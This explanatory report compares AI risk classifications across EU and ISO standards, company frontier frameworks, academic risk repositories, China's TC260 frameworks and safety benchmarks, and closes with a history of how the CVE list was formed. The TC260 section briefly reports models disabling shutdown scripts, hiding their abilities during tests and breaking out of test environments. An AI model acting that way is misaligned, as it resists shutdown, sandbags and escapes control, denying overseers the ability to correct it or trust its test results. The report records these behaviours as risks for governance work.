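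EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to reach an enquiry. The Commission issued its request in May 2023, and the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft failed because too few national bodies supported it, both by simple count and when weighted by population, and national bodies submitted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The working group revised the text, and a second vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October.

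The enquiry began 29 months after the request, and adoption came less than nine months after that, so most of the delay occurred before anyone voted.

### A process without a list of risks

Two international standards matter most for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, the policies and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI.

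The guidance on risk criteria, the terms by which an organisation judges how much a risk matters, is a good example of the approach. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, summarise what ISO/IEC 23894 advises an organisation to consider:

- how it will define and measure consequences, both good and bad, and their likelihood
- how it will determine the level of risk
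- how it will keep its measurements consistent
- how it will account for several risks that combine or follow one another

A developer could apply this advice to OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, to SB 53's threshold of more than 50, or even to a list of risks that left out biological weapons. An auditor might reasonably object to such an obvious omission, because ISO 31000 calls for a comprehensive search for risks that considers effects on individuals, communities and vulnerable groups. But the standard does not determine whether manipulation should be listed alongside cyberattacks.

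These standards therefore do not settle which risk categories to use. Two companies could meet the same standard with different lists of risks, and each could call its list the result of a recognised process. But a standard that names no dangers does not go out of date when a new danger appears, which is an advantage because ISO typically revises such documents every five years.

SC 42's proposal on generative AI would fill part of the gap. According to the proposal form, ISO/IEC 23894 covers some objectives and sources of AI risk, but none specific to generative AI. The risks the proposal lists include help with CBRN weapons and malware, false content, manipulation through over-reliance, leaks of sensitive information and copyright infringement. The list is closer to NIST's twelve risks than to any company's framework, and like NIST's, it has no entry for loss of control. The proposed project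 leader had an Alibaba email address, so an employee of a Chinese developer may have a large influence on the final wording.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The proposal also balances many of the dangers with benefits. For example, easier access to knowledge might help someone build a weapon, but it also makes researchers more productive. This fits ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own.

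Safety standards define risk more narrowly. ISO 14971, on medical devices, defines it by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act uses almost the same definition, and its requirements for high-risk systems protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission needed standards built on this definition because the Act protects people who have no say in a company's objectives.

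A hypothetical company sells software for monitoring online exams. Each year the software monitors 1,000 honest students with conditions that cause involuntary movements, and it wrongly flags 40 of them for cheating. Universities fail 20 of those 40. The company's stated objectives are to win contracts and keep its costs down. The universities handle all appeals, and no customer has complained or is likely to.

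Under ISO 31000, the company could leave this problem out of its risk assessment, because the false accusations don't affect its objectives. But each student in the group has a 2 per cent chance per year of failing unjustly because of a disability. Under the Act's harm-based definition, that is a risk to a fundamental right, whatever its effect on the company. Conversely, a possible price rise by the company's cloud provider is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under the Act.

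A company that listed fairness among its objectives would catch the exam problem under either definition. But ISO 31000 lets each company choose its objectives, and a regulator cannot rely on every company to include fairness.

This difference helps explain why ISO/IEC 42001 will not serve as the harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting it as a European standard, but ETUC explains that EN 18286 is the candidate for meeting the Act's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not give a company the presumption of compliance.

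Fundamental rights are still hard to fit into a formula designed for injuries. Engineers can estimate how often a machine will crush a hand, and most people would agree on how bad that is. Judging whether 20 unjust exam failures are worse than one broken arm is much harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists translating such harms into risk management terms among the field's unsolved problems.

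### Late standards and a later law

The European standard most relevant to risk categories is prEN 18228, a draft on risk management. It supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a risk management system for high-risk AI. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with possible effects on individuals, organisations, markets and society. The working group reviewed more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions before finishing the text in December 2025. The enquiry on the draft ran until the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

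JTC 21 had also begun a catalogue of risks, but it set this aside to finish the main standard, which covers the process for managing risks, sooner. It planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. Portail Qualité lists a planned technical report called "Check List for AI Risks Management", which is probably the same project. Technical reports offer information and set no requirements, so the catalogue will probably carry less authority than the standard.

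Other drafts were further behind. The Commission found that the cybersecurity draft needed substantial changes, so a rewrite began. The standard on bias was still in development in July 2026.

CEN and CENELEC had taken emergency measures the previous autumn to have the standards the Commission had requested ready by the end of 2026. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), in September they postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not requested until those standards had been through their enquiries. In October they had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote for any draft that passed its enquiry and leave the comments for the next edition, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains.

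Several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The history of EN 18286 partly supports their concern. It failed its enquiry, so it did not qualify for the shortcut, but a draft that narrowly passed could become a standard with many objections unanswered. Skipping the vote also saves only a few months in a process that took more than three years. The small drafting group probably saves more time, since it addresses the slowest part.

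Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the duties for high-risk systems should apply only once the standards and other support tools were available. Its representatives attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The proposal would have given a technical committee some influence over when a law passed by elected legislators took effect. The amendment that became law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave stand-alone systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

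The extra time may be just enough. EN 18286 took almost six months to go from the end of its enquiry to adoption. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would be ready around January 2027, and companies would have less than a year to apply it, minus the time the Commission needs to review it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only postponed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without reducing them. She objects to the duties themselves, which better standards could clarify but not remove.

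Outsiders have had difficulty following the work because JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential until the enquiry, by which time the working group has settled most of the wording. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

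### Where company frameworks and standards disagree

The Oxford study by Ziosi and colleagues compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. Even the terms that the frameworks and standards share can mislead readers.

| Step | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Starts from a system's intended use and surroundings | Covers models with no single intended use |
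| Identifying risks | Procedures for finding risks | Mostly a list chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyberattacks |
| Setting limits | Based on how likely and how severe a harm is | Based mainly on what a model can do |
| "Evaluation" | Comparing a risk with the limits | Testing a model's capabilities |
| Reducing risk | A justified plan for "treatment", with a check on the risk that remains | "Safeguards" or "mitigations", often with little detail on how the company will apply them |

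The largest disagreement is about risk limits. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. AI companies' thresholds mostly describe what a model could help someone do, and the companies rarely explain what probability of harm each threshold represents. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's High level in biology represents as much risk as its High level in cybersecurity.

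The companies have a reasonable defence, since AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's and a made-up probability could be worse than an honest description. But a company that decides a model is safe enough to release has already made some judgement about probability, and the standards would require it to write that judgement down.

The companies are ahead in other respects. Their frameworks include outside testing of models, staged release and early signs that trigger deeper testing, all of which the general standards rarely cover. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want future standards to combine these practices with the older ones of justifying criteria, admitting uncertainty and checking that safeguards work.

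One of their recommendations would also bring company categories closer to becoming standards. They suggest that a framework should state its criteria for which risks are in scope, "such as plausibility, severity, measurability, and immediacy", which are very close to OpenAI's criteria. If a standards body turned these examples into requirements, the standard would exclude risks that nobody can yet measure, as OpenAI's framework does.

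*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is more critical of the companies' approach. Capability thresholds are poorly suited to fundamental rights, because testing only a model's performance may not reveal discrimination. The paper also criticises how companies measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline. European transport regulation also compares a new system with the best existing one, but AI companies have no agreed baseline. Some use their competitors' models as the baseline, which could hide a rise in danger across the industry.

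The standards are also hard to apply to frontier models. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation is expected to identify its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer of AI. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model and sells it to hospitals may have all three roles. Asking for a system's intended use is similarly unhelpful when the same model can write poetry and find software flaws.

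### A standard for frontier models

The clearest attempt to write a formal standard for these models is American. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited participants to join a project called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS, a standards developer accredited by ANSI, runs it as project 594. ANSI's announcement, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), mentions risks to public safety and security, including advanced cyber and biological threats, but not manipulation, discrimination or loss of control.

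The chosen examples match the interests of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, whose director endorsed the project in the announcement. According to *Our mission*, the Forum focuses on CBRN and advanced cyber threats, and its mandate includes supporting standards. Nine months before the announcement, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked NIST to treat frontier frameworks as a distinct instrument in a planned standard on testing. It argued that harms involving biology and cybersecurity could be irreversible, fast and large. This reasoning resembles OpenAI's test for deciding which risks to track.

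The INCITS project is open to government, academia and civil society, so the companies do not control the result. But newcomers would start from what is already in the announcement, and would have to argue for adding a risk such as manipulation.

SC 42 has approved a broader project on large language models, ISO/IEC 26200, which will cover testing, bias, security and responsible use in fields such as healthcare and finance. The American National Standards Institute also runs SC 42's secretariat, so it would be easy to propose a finished INCITS standard for international adoption, though national bodies from other countries would still have to approve it. If the INCITS standard covered only biological and cyber threats, a company that had signed the EU Code would still have to assess manipulation and loss of control separately, even if it followed the standard in full.

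## What do lists built from other starting points include?

Frontier AI frameworks start from the ways a new model could cause thousands of deaths or billions in losses. Researchers who started from companies' terms of use, existing law or the academic literature produced much longer lists. These lists cover most of the dangers in the frameworks and add many everyday harms, such as harassment, leaks of personal data and worse working conditions.

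### 314 risks from 24 policies

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers from several American universities and the company Virtue AI collected rules on how people may use generative AI. They used eight government policies from the EU, the United States and mainland China, and 16 policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The researchers read each document line by line, listed every risk it named and merged descriptions that meant the same thing. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a professional's review, while Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of such professions. The researchers put both rules in a shared category, but gave separate entries to accounting and government services, which only Google mentioned. They avoided using language models for this work because the models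 might invent risks.

"AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)" lists 314 specific risks, grouped into 45 categories and then into four broad classes: system and operational risks (38 entries), content safety (79), societal risks (52), and legal and rights-related risks (145). The last class is the largest mainly because it counts combinations as separate risks. The paper combines 20 protected characteristics, such as caste and pregnancy, with several kinds of discriminatory activity to get 60 entries, and produces 72 privacy entries in a similar way. These combinations account for 42 per cent of the list.

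All the companies' policies mentioned privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment and other crimes, and nearly all covered child sexual abuse material. They agreed less on the details. The researchers found 11 forms of harassment across the documents, but no company named more than six.

DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies, were the only ones to forbid disrupting social order, which includes subverting state authority. Only OpenAI's 2024 policy covered discouraging people from voting.

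No company mentioned the disempowerment of workers, for example through intrusive surveillance or worse jobs. Among the government policies, only President Biden's 2023 executive order did, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The paper lists ten categories that all three jurisdictions share, though its text gives the total as seven. They include automated decisions, unsafe autonomous operation, discrimination and privacy. But governments often name a risk without requiring anyone to act on it. The researchers found 23 categories in the EU's AI Act and data protection law, counting the explanatory recitals, but only seven were attached to mandatory requirements in the AI Act.

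*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* concludes that governments could require more without further burdening some companies, because company policies cover more risks than the law does. This is doubtful, because a company can forbid harassment by adding a sentence to its terms of use, which makes the user responsible, but it needs staff and money to test whether its model helps people harass others. DeepSeek and Baidu even state in their disclaimers that users bear all the risks of using the service.

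The researchers left out frontier AI frameworks because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with binding law. This choice affects what the list can show about loss of control. Only 6 of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed unsafe autonomous operation, but terms of use are addressed to users, so they cover things a customer might do, such as building a weapon, and can't forbid a model to escape.

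### Seven domains from 43 documents

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from existing classifications of AI risk. They searched academic databases, selected documents by rules set in advance, asked the documents' authors to suggest more, and followed citations in both directions. They extracted 777 risks from 43 documents, recording a quotation and page number for each risk. The project is based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and is usually called the MIT AI Risk Repository.

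Some of the documents classified causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, and others classified hazards, such as noisy training data. These categories did not fit into one scheme, so the researchers built two. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 23 subdomains.

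Suppose a manager tells a hiring system to reject applicants over 50. The domain is discrimination, the cause is human and the harm is intentional. If the system instead learns from past hiring records to reject older applicants, the domain is the same, but the cause is the AI system and the harm is unintentional. American guidance on misuse would exclude the second case because nobody intended the harm. In the repository, 37 per cent of risks were unintentional and 35 per cent intentional, with the rest unclear.

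| Domain | Share of the 777 risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 24% | 76% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 18% | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 16% | 71% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 68% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 14% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8% | 41% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 44% |

The documents covered an average of seven subdomains, and none covered more than 16. The first domain is common partly because it includes ordinary unreliability, which 59 per cent of the documents mentioned. AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones appeared in 46 per cent, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in 54 per cent. Unfair discrimination, which the drafters of the EU Code removed from their main list, appeared in 63 per cent.

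*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The percentages above apply only to the first 43 documents.

### Why counting mentions does not measure importance

The number of entries depends on how finely writers divide a subject. If all the original entries remained, the 31 added documents contributed 948 risks, or about 31 each, compared with 18 each for the first 43, but their categories may just be narrower. Listing ten kinds of bias and one kind of biological attack doesn't show that bias is ten times as important.

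The documents also draw on one another. If ten papers copy a hazard from an eleventh, the hazard gets eleven mentions but has no more evidence behind it. New dangers get too few mentions because few people have had time to write about them. Only 20 per cent of the original documents discussed AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and cyber offence. That count came before models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026.

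Counting real incidents instead of mentions would tie each entry to something that happened. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the AIAAIC repository, a collection of more than 2,200 AI incidents from the media. Later researchers expanded its categories into nine types of harm and 69 subtypes. But a collection like this misses harms that journalists don't notice, and it can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

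These counts don't measure how likely or severe a harm is. Slattery and colleagues suggest combining their taxonomy with expert ratings to set priorities. On its own, the repository is more useful for finding harms that a list has left out. A company may have a good reason to omit a harm found in most other lists, but it should be able to explain that reason.

### China's list comes from the state

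In China, a state standards committee, not developers, writes the general list of AI risks. The committee, TC260, works under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a document from a European standards project in China, describes the first version as an effort to build consensus among governments, companies, researchers and others.

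The CAC guided the project, but companies still have some influence over the text. Version 2.0 acknowledges Alibaba and Huawei as contributors, alongside universities, research laboratories and technical organisations close to the government (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
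| Top-level classes | Inherent risks and application risks | Adds derivative risks | Keeps all three |
| Loss of control | A possible future danger, among the ethical risks | Human control comes first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI | A derivative risk, with related behaviour also listed under the other two classes |
| Grading principles | None | Based on use, level of intelligence and scale | Based on the same three factors |

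Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as false outputs, poisoned training data or faulty chips. Application risks arise when people use or misuse it, for example when an AI agent has more permissions than it needs or a robot injures someone. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, culture, ethics and the environment.

TC260 took catastrophic risks more seriously in version 2.0 than in the previous version. It warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended removing sensitive material on these subjects from training data. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to keep people in control. Sheehan and Singer quote the Chinese law professor Hong Yanqing, who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

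The following year, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cited reports that some of these concerns had already come true, with models disabling shutdown scripts, hiding their abilities during tests or breaking out of test environments into real systems. The committee classes such behaviour as an inherent risk of models. It classes agents launching cyberattacks on their own initiative during a legitimate task as an application risk, and AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk.

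A single incident could therefore fall into all three classes, whereas the EU Code has one heading for loss of control. The Chinese arrangement helps engineers because TC260 provides separate technical countermeasures for each class, so they can work on the faulty shutdown mechanism and the excessive permissions separately. But officials may find it harder to see how serious the whole incident is.

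In the foreword to version 3.0, TC260 also observes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and asks whether people might become unable to foresee and control the speed and direction of its development. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank also acknowledged loss of control, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

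The committee's list also includes the risk that foreign governments will use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips, software and services, which would mainly harm the country's AI industry. The EU Code's specified risks and the Western companies' thresholds leave this out. Whoever writes a risk list decides whose losses to include, and a state committee is more likely than a foreign company to include those of China's AI industry.

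### Grading the use, and testing the answers

Unlike the companies' capability thresholds, China's grading principles take account of where and how widely people use a system. Suppose a hospital chain uses a fairly weak model to decide which of its 2 million patients need urgent care, while 50 researchers use a much stronger model to summarise papers. The researchers' model would get more attention under a company's threshold, but the hospital chain's model could well get the higher grade under China's principles, because a mistake would affect more people and could be fatal.

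This approach resembles the risk tiers that Caputo and colleagues proposed and has the same weakness. A developer may not know who will use a model or for what, especially if anyone can download it. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", but note that TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt it.

The framework is voluntary. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. The framework could also lead to firmer rules fairly quickly, since TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0 and invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard ten days after version 2.0.

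TC260's rules for chatbots are much more exact than version 2.0 of the framework, which handles loss of control mainly through principles and recommended safeguards. The committee's 2024 *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. A provider must test its chatbot on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

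This difference reflects political priorities. Sheehan and Singer explain that the main motive for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and employment playing a smaller part. It is also easier to judge whether a chatbot has given a forbidden answer than whether a model would resist being shut down.

Chinese companies have largely adopted the government's content categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies with China's 2023 rules for generative AI services and found that each covered more than 90 per cent of the rules' 20 categories. The two categories missing from both policies were unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated fields. The comparison covers only written policies, which may differ from how the companies' models behave.

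Chinese officials acknowledge that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, called for more routine testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards, as reported in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### How a list spreads through software

MLCommons's hazard list spread through a benchmark and a filter. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers that was already known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. In April 2024 it released a trial safety benchmark with a list of 13 hazards. The benchmark used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether a chatbot's answers were safe.

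A classifier of this kind reads a user's request or a model's answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and gives the category of any violation. The first Llama Guard used Meta's own six categories. For Llama Guard 2, released the same month as the trial benchmark, Meta switched to the MLCommons list and covered 11 of its 13 hazards. Meta left out elections and defamation because judging them often requires up-to-date facts. Llama Guard 3 covered all 13 and added a category for the abuse of code interpreters, which let a model run programs.

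A developer who installs Llama Guard gets its categories by default. If a user asks a chatbot for instructions to make a nerve agent, the filter can flag the request under "indiscriminate weapons" even if the developer never defined that category. But the filter has no category for a hiring model that gives older applicants slightly lower scores. Developers can change the categories, but that takes extra work.

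The full benchmark, AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12 hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate
- privacy, intellectual property and defamation
- specialised advice and sexual content

AILuminate no longer had a separate heading for elections, but Meta kept one in Llama Guard 4 the following year. A category can therefore stay in a widely used tool after the group that wrote the category has reorganised its own list.

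The list suits the AILuminate benchmark, which sends a chatbot one prompt at a time and judges each answer, so a harm must be visible in a single answer to count. This works well for detecting instructions to commit a crime, but not for detecting a model that behaves well in conversation and then exceeds its permissions during a week-long task.

Golpayegani and colleagues built a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks from the AI Act and ISO/IEC standards, including the guidance on risk management. This format makes it easier to reuse than most risk taxonomies, which exist only as text in research papers. They added the vocabulary to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared resource that software developers can build into compliance tools. Developers who use it may adopt ISO definitions without buying the standards.

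### Six harms across the lists

The table shows which of six harms are covered by each of these lists and by the EU Code's four specified systemic risks. "Yes" means only that a list covers the harm. The last two harms are prominent in several of the longer lists but are not among the Code's four. NIST's twelve risks include discrimination but have no heading for harm to workers.

| Harm | AIR 2024 | MIT repository | TC260 frameworks | AILuminate | One of the EU Code's four? |
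|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under non-violent crimes | Yes |
| Loss of control | In part, as unsafe autonomous operation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate heading | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, under hate | No |
| Harm to workers | Yes, from one American order | Yes | Yes | No | No |

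## How did software security agree on what counts as a vulnerability?

In the late 1990s, companies that sold security tools kept incompatible databases of known software flaws. Each company named the flaws and divided them up in its own way. CVE, which gives each known flaw a single identifier, began as an attempt to connect these databases.

MITRE, a non-profit company that provides technical support to the US government, used tools from several vendors to protect its own network. Scanners checked its computers for known flaws, and intrusion detection systems watched for attacks. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes what happened when two MITRE employees, Mann and Christey, tried to combine the results. One scanner had 13 probes for flaws in the Network File System (NFS), which lets computers share files. Searching for NFS gave 20 hits in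 one database and 4 in another. All 13 probes cited the same six advisories from CERT, a response centre for computer security incidents. Nobody could tell from these figures how many NFS flaws existed.

Names were just as inconsistent. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists the dozen names that leading organisations used in 1998 for one flaw in phf, a phone-book program for web servers. MITRE's staff had to read the descriptions to judge whether two tools referred to the same flaw.

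Matching every pair of n databases takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so 12 databases need 66. Matching each database to one common list takes only 12, and each new database adds one more. Mann and Christey acknowledged that matching through a common list could lose some precision, but nobody was maintaining the 66 direct comparisons.

### Names before categories

Several researchers were already trying to classify vulnerabilities, but they disagreed about how. Mann and Christey thought it would be a mistake to wait for them. They pointed out that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table. The list had let chemists communicate while they worked out how the elements were related. Mann and Christey therefore proposed to give each flaw only a unique name and a short description.

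AI companies worked in the opposite order. They started with broad headings such as cybersecurity and autonomy, then had to decide what belonged under each.

Even a simple list requires a choice about how specific its entries should be. "Buffer overflow", an error in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold, is too broad for a single entry because it covers a huge number of flaws. An entry for every faulty line of code would be too detailed for most users. Mann and Christey believed that security tools had already converged on a level between these two, and recommended copying it.

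MITRE's draft list had 663 entries by April 1999. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) reports that MITRE compiled it from a vulnerability database, six scanners, the attack signatures of an intrusion detection system and a hacker site's collection of exploits. This choice of sources favoured the flaws that commercial tools could already detect.

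Insecure settings did not fit well in the CVE list. Dozens or even hundreds of well-known accounts had no password, and a separate entry for each would have made the list too long. CVE treated them as instances of one general problem, so an administrator still needed the tool's own report to learn which password to change. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE about 8,400 records of older problems. MITRE set aside 1,100 of them for further study, and many of those described insecure configurations. A coding error was more likely than a factory password to get its own number, even though an attacker can do as much damage with either.

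The editors also needed rules for when to split a report into several entries. Under the rules they adopted in early 2001, two buffer overflows in the same version of a program shared one CVE number, while a buffer overflow and a different type of error got separate numbers. A program with five overflows could therefore have fewer CVE numbers than a program with two faults of different types. Entry counts in the MIT AI Risk Repository are a similarly unreliable measure of the number of risks.

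### Is finger a vulnerability?

MITRE formed an Editorial Board in May 1999 to check the draft. Its members came mainly from security vendors, universities, research laboratories and response teams, and they soon disagreed about the word "vulnerability".

Their usual example was finger, a service that gives out information about a computer's users, such as their account names. Finger works as designed, but an attacker can use the account names to guess passwords, so some organisations forbid the service.

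Members with an academic outlook generally wanted to keep "vulnerability" for flaws that directly let an attacker compromise a system. Many who worked for tool vendors or response teams preferred a broader meaning because their customers used the word broadly. On 16 August Steven Christey, who moderated the Board, proposed the broad definition. In his email to the CVE Editorial Board (1999), he admitted that most of the written discussion had supported the narrow one, but he had learned from a meeting and from votes on individual flaws that quieter members disagreed. He also argued, reasonably, that anyone who wanted only the narrow category could extract it from a broad list, whereas nobody could recover the missing entries from a narrow one.

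Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who had hosted the workshop where Mann and Christey presented their paper, refused to vote. He told the CVE Editorial Board that the project might change what people meant by "vulnerability", just as popular use had changed the meaning of "hacker". Marc Dacier of IBM took the same position.

Christey and Mann then suggested a second word, "exposure", for anything that broke a reasonable security policy but was not strictly a vulnerability. In their email to the CVE Editorial Board, they proposed keeping the initials CVE but changing the name from "Common Vulnerability Enumeration" to "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures", so that the name would not use the disputed word "vulnerability" too broadly. The Board accepted the definitions that August, and the CVE Program's *Definition* page records them.

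| | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Who would object to it | Anyone with a security policy that takes attackers into account | Organisations with some reasonable security policies, but not all |
| What it lets an attacker do | Run commands as another user, get at restricted data, pose as someone else, or stop a service from working | Gather information, hide activity, or use an easily compromised feature or a common point of entry |
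| Example | A password file that anyone can change | Running finger |

Stephen Northcutt (1999), a Board member from the Pentagon's missile defence organisation, asked whether this was a "back door way to call finger a vulnerability". Mike Prosser, who worked for a security vendor, replied that it depended on an organisation's policy, since organisations that needed finger accepted the risk and others could forbid it. Northcutt agreed but still could not see why exposures belonged on the same list, and joked that they could start another one.

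The Board wanted 300 approved entries in time for a security conference, so it put off deciding how to mark each entry as a vulnerability or an exposure until after the launch. In 2002 a finished entry still had only a name, a description and references, and users had no simple way to tell the two apart, which largely justified Northcutt's worry.

Spafford won the argument about the list's title but had less success changing ordinary usage. In PortSwigger's *CVE board looks ahead to the next 20 years of vulnerability identification*, Chris Levendis, then head of the CVE Program, described its work as identifying and naming "vulnerabilities" and did not mention exposures. The compromise let the two sides publish a list together without agreeing on what "vulnerability" meant.

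### Why the other lists lost

CVE's success was not assured in 1999. Marcus Ranum, chief executive of the security company Network Flight Recorder, doubted that vendors had had much real input, even though one of his senior staff sat on the CVE Editorial Board. His product could not use CVE numbers throughout until he added more than 500 alerts to CVE, so he preferred to wait for customers to ask. Bill Royds (1999), replying to Ranum on a mailing list, complained that the Board included no users, such as system administrators. Two weeks later, the Board's *Editorial Board Review Meeting Summary* (1999) listed "end users" first among the groups the Board still needed to recruit.

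CVE's main advantage over the existing databases was that anyone could use and redistribute it. Some of the most complete databases belonged to companies that restricted copying. A vendor would also have been reluctant to build its product around a competitor's names for vulnerabilities, but MITRE was not a competitor because it sold no scanner.

MITRE kept the detail in the CVE list to a minimum. Users asked for risk levels, affected operating systems and information about fixes, but MITRE declined, partly because the list would then have competed more directly with commercial databases. Vendors could therefore support CVE and still sell those details.

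Joining also took little effort. A "CVE-compatible" product could keep its own names for vulnerabilities as long as users could also use the CVE names, and at first a vendor only had to declare that it intended to comply. Vendors had declared 15 such products by October 1999 and 81 by May 2002. NIST recommended that federal agencies use compatible products where possible, which gave vendors a commercial reason to join. The CVE list grew from 321 entries at its launch in September 1999 to more than 1,077 in October 2000, according to the CVE Program's *2000 News* (2000). As of May 2001, there was no competing naming standard, according to an article for vendors on the security site HITB.

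CVE's growth fits the process Arthur and David described, but this does not mean CVE was a bad choice, because none of its rivals was both complete and free to copy.

The year in each CVE number, such as CVE-1999-0067, does look like lock-in. Martin and colleagues warned in 2002 that it could mislead people because it was not always the year in which a flaw became public. They suggested a workable alternative, a plain serial number such as CVE12345, but vendors would have had to update their products and people would have had to learn the new system. The numbers still contain the year, and it still causes confusion, although the harm is small. In August 2023, developers of the file-transfer program curl were puzzled to find a new entry numbered 2020 for a bug they had fixed in 2019.

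### How vendors came to number their own flaws

In November 1999 MITRE was still the only organisation that could assign CVE numbers. Some vendors on the Board wanted numbers for flaws they had not yet announced, so they could include the numbers in their first public warnings. But a Board vote would have meant showing competitors the details of those flaws. As a stopgap, those vendors could deal privately with MITRE.

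The longer-term solution was the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that receives a block of numbers and assigns them itself. By 2002, major software vendors could become CNAs, and so could neutral organisations that passed reports between researchers and vendors. Researchers who found a flaw in a CNA vendor's product had to ask that vendor for a number. This reduced leaks and saved MITRE work, but it let vendors make the first decision on whether their own products had a vulnerability.

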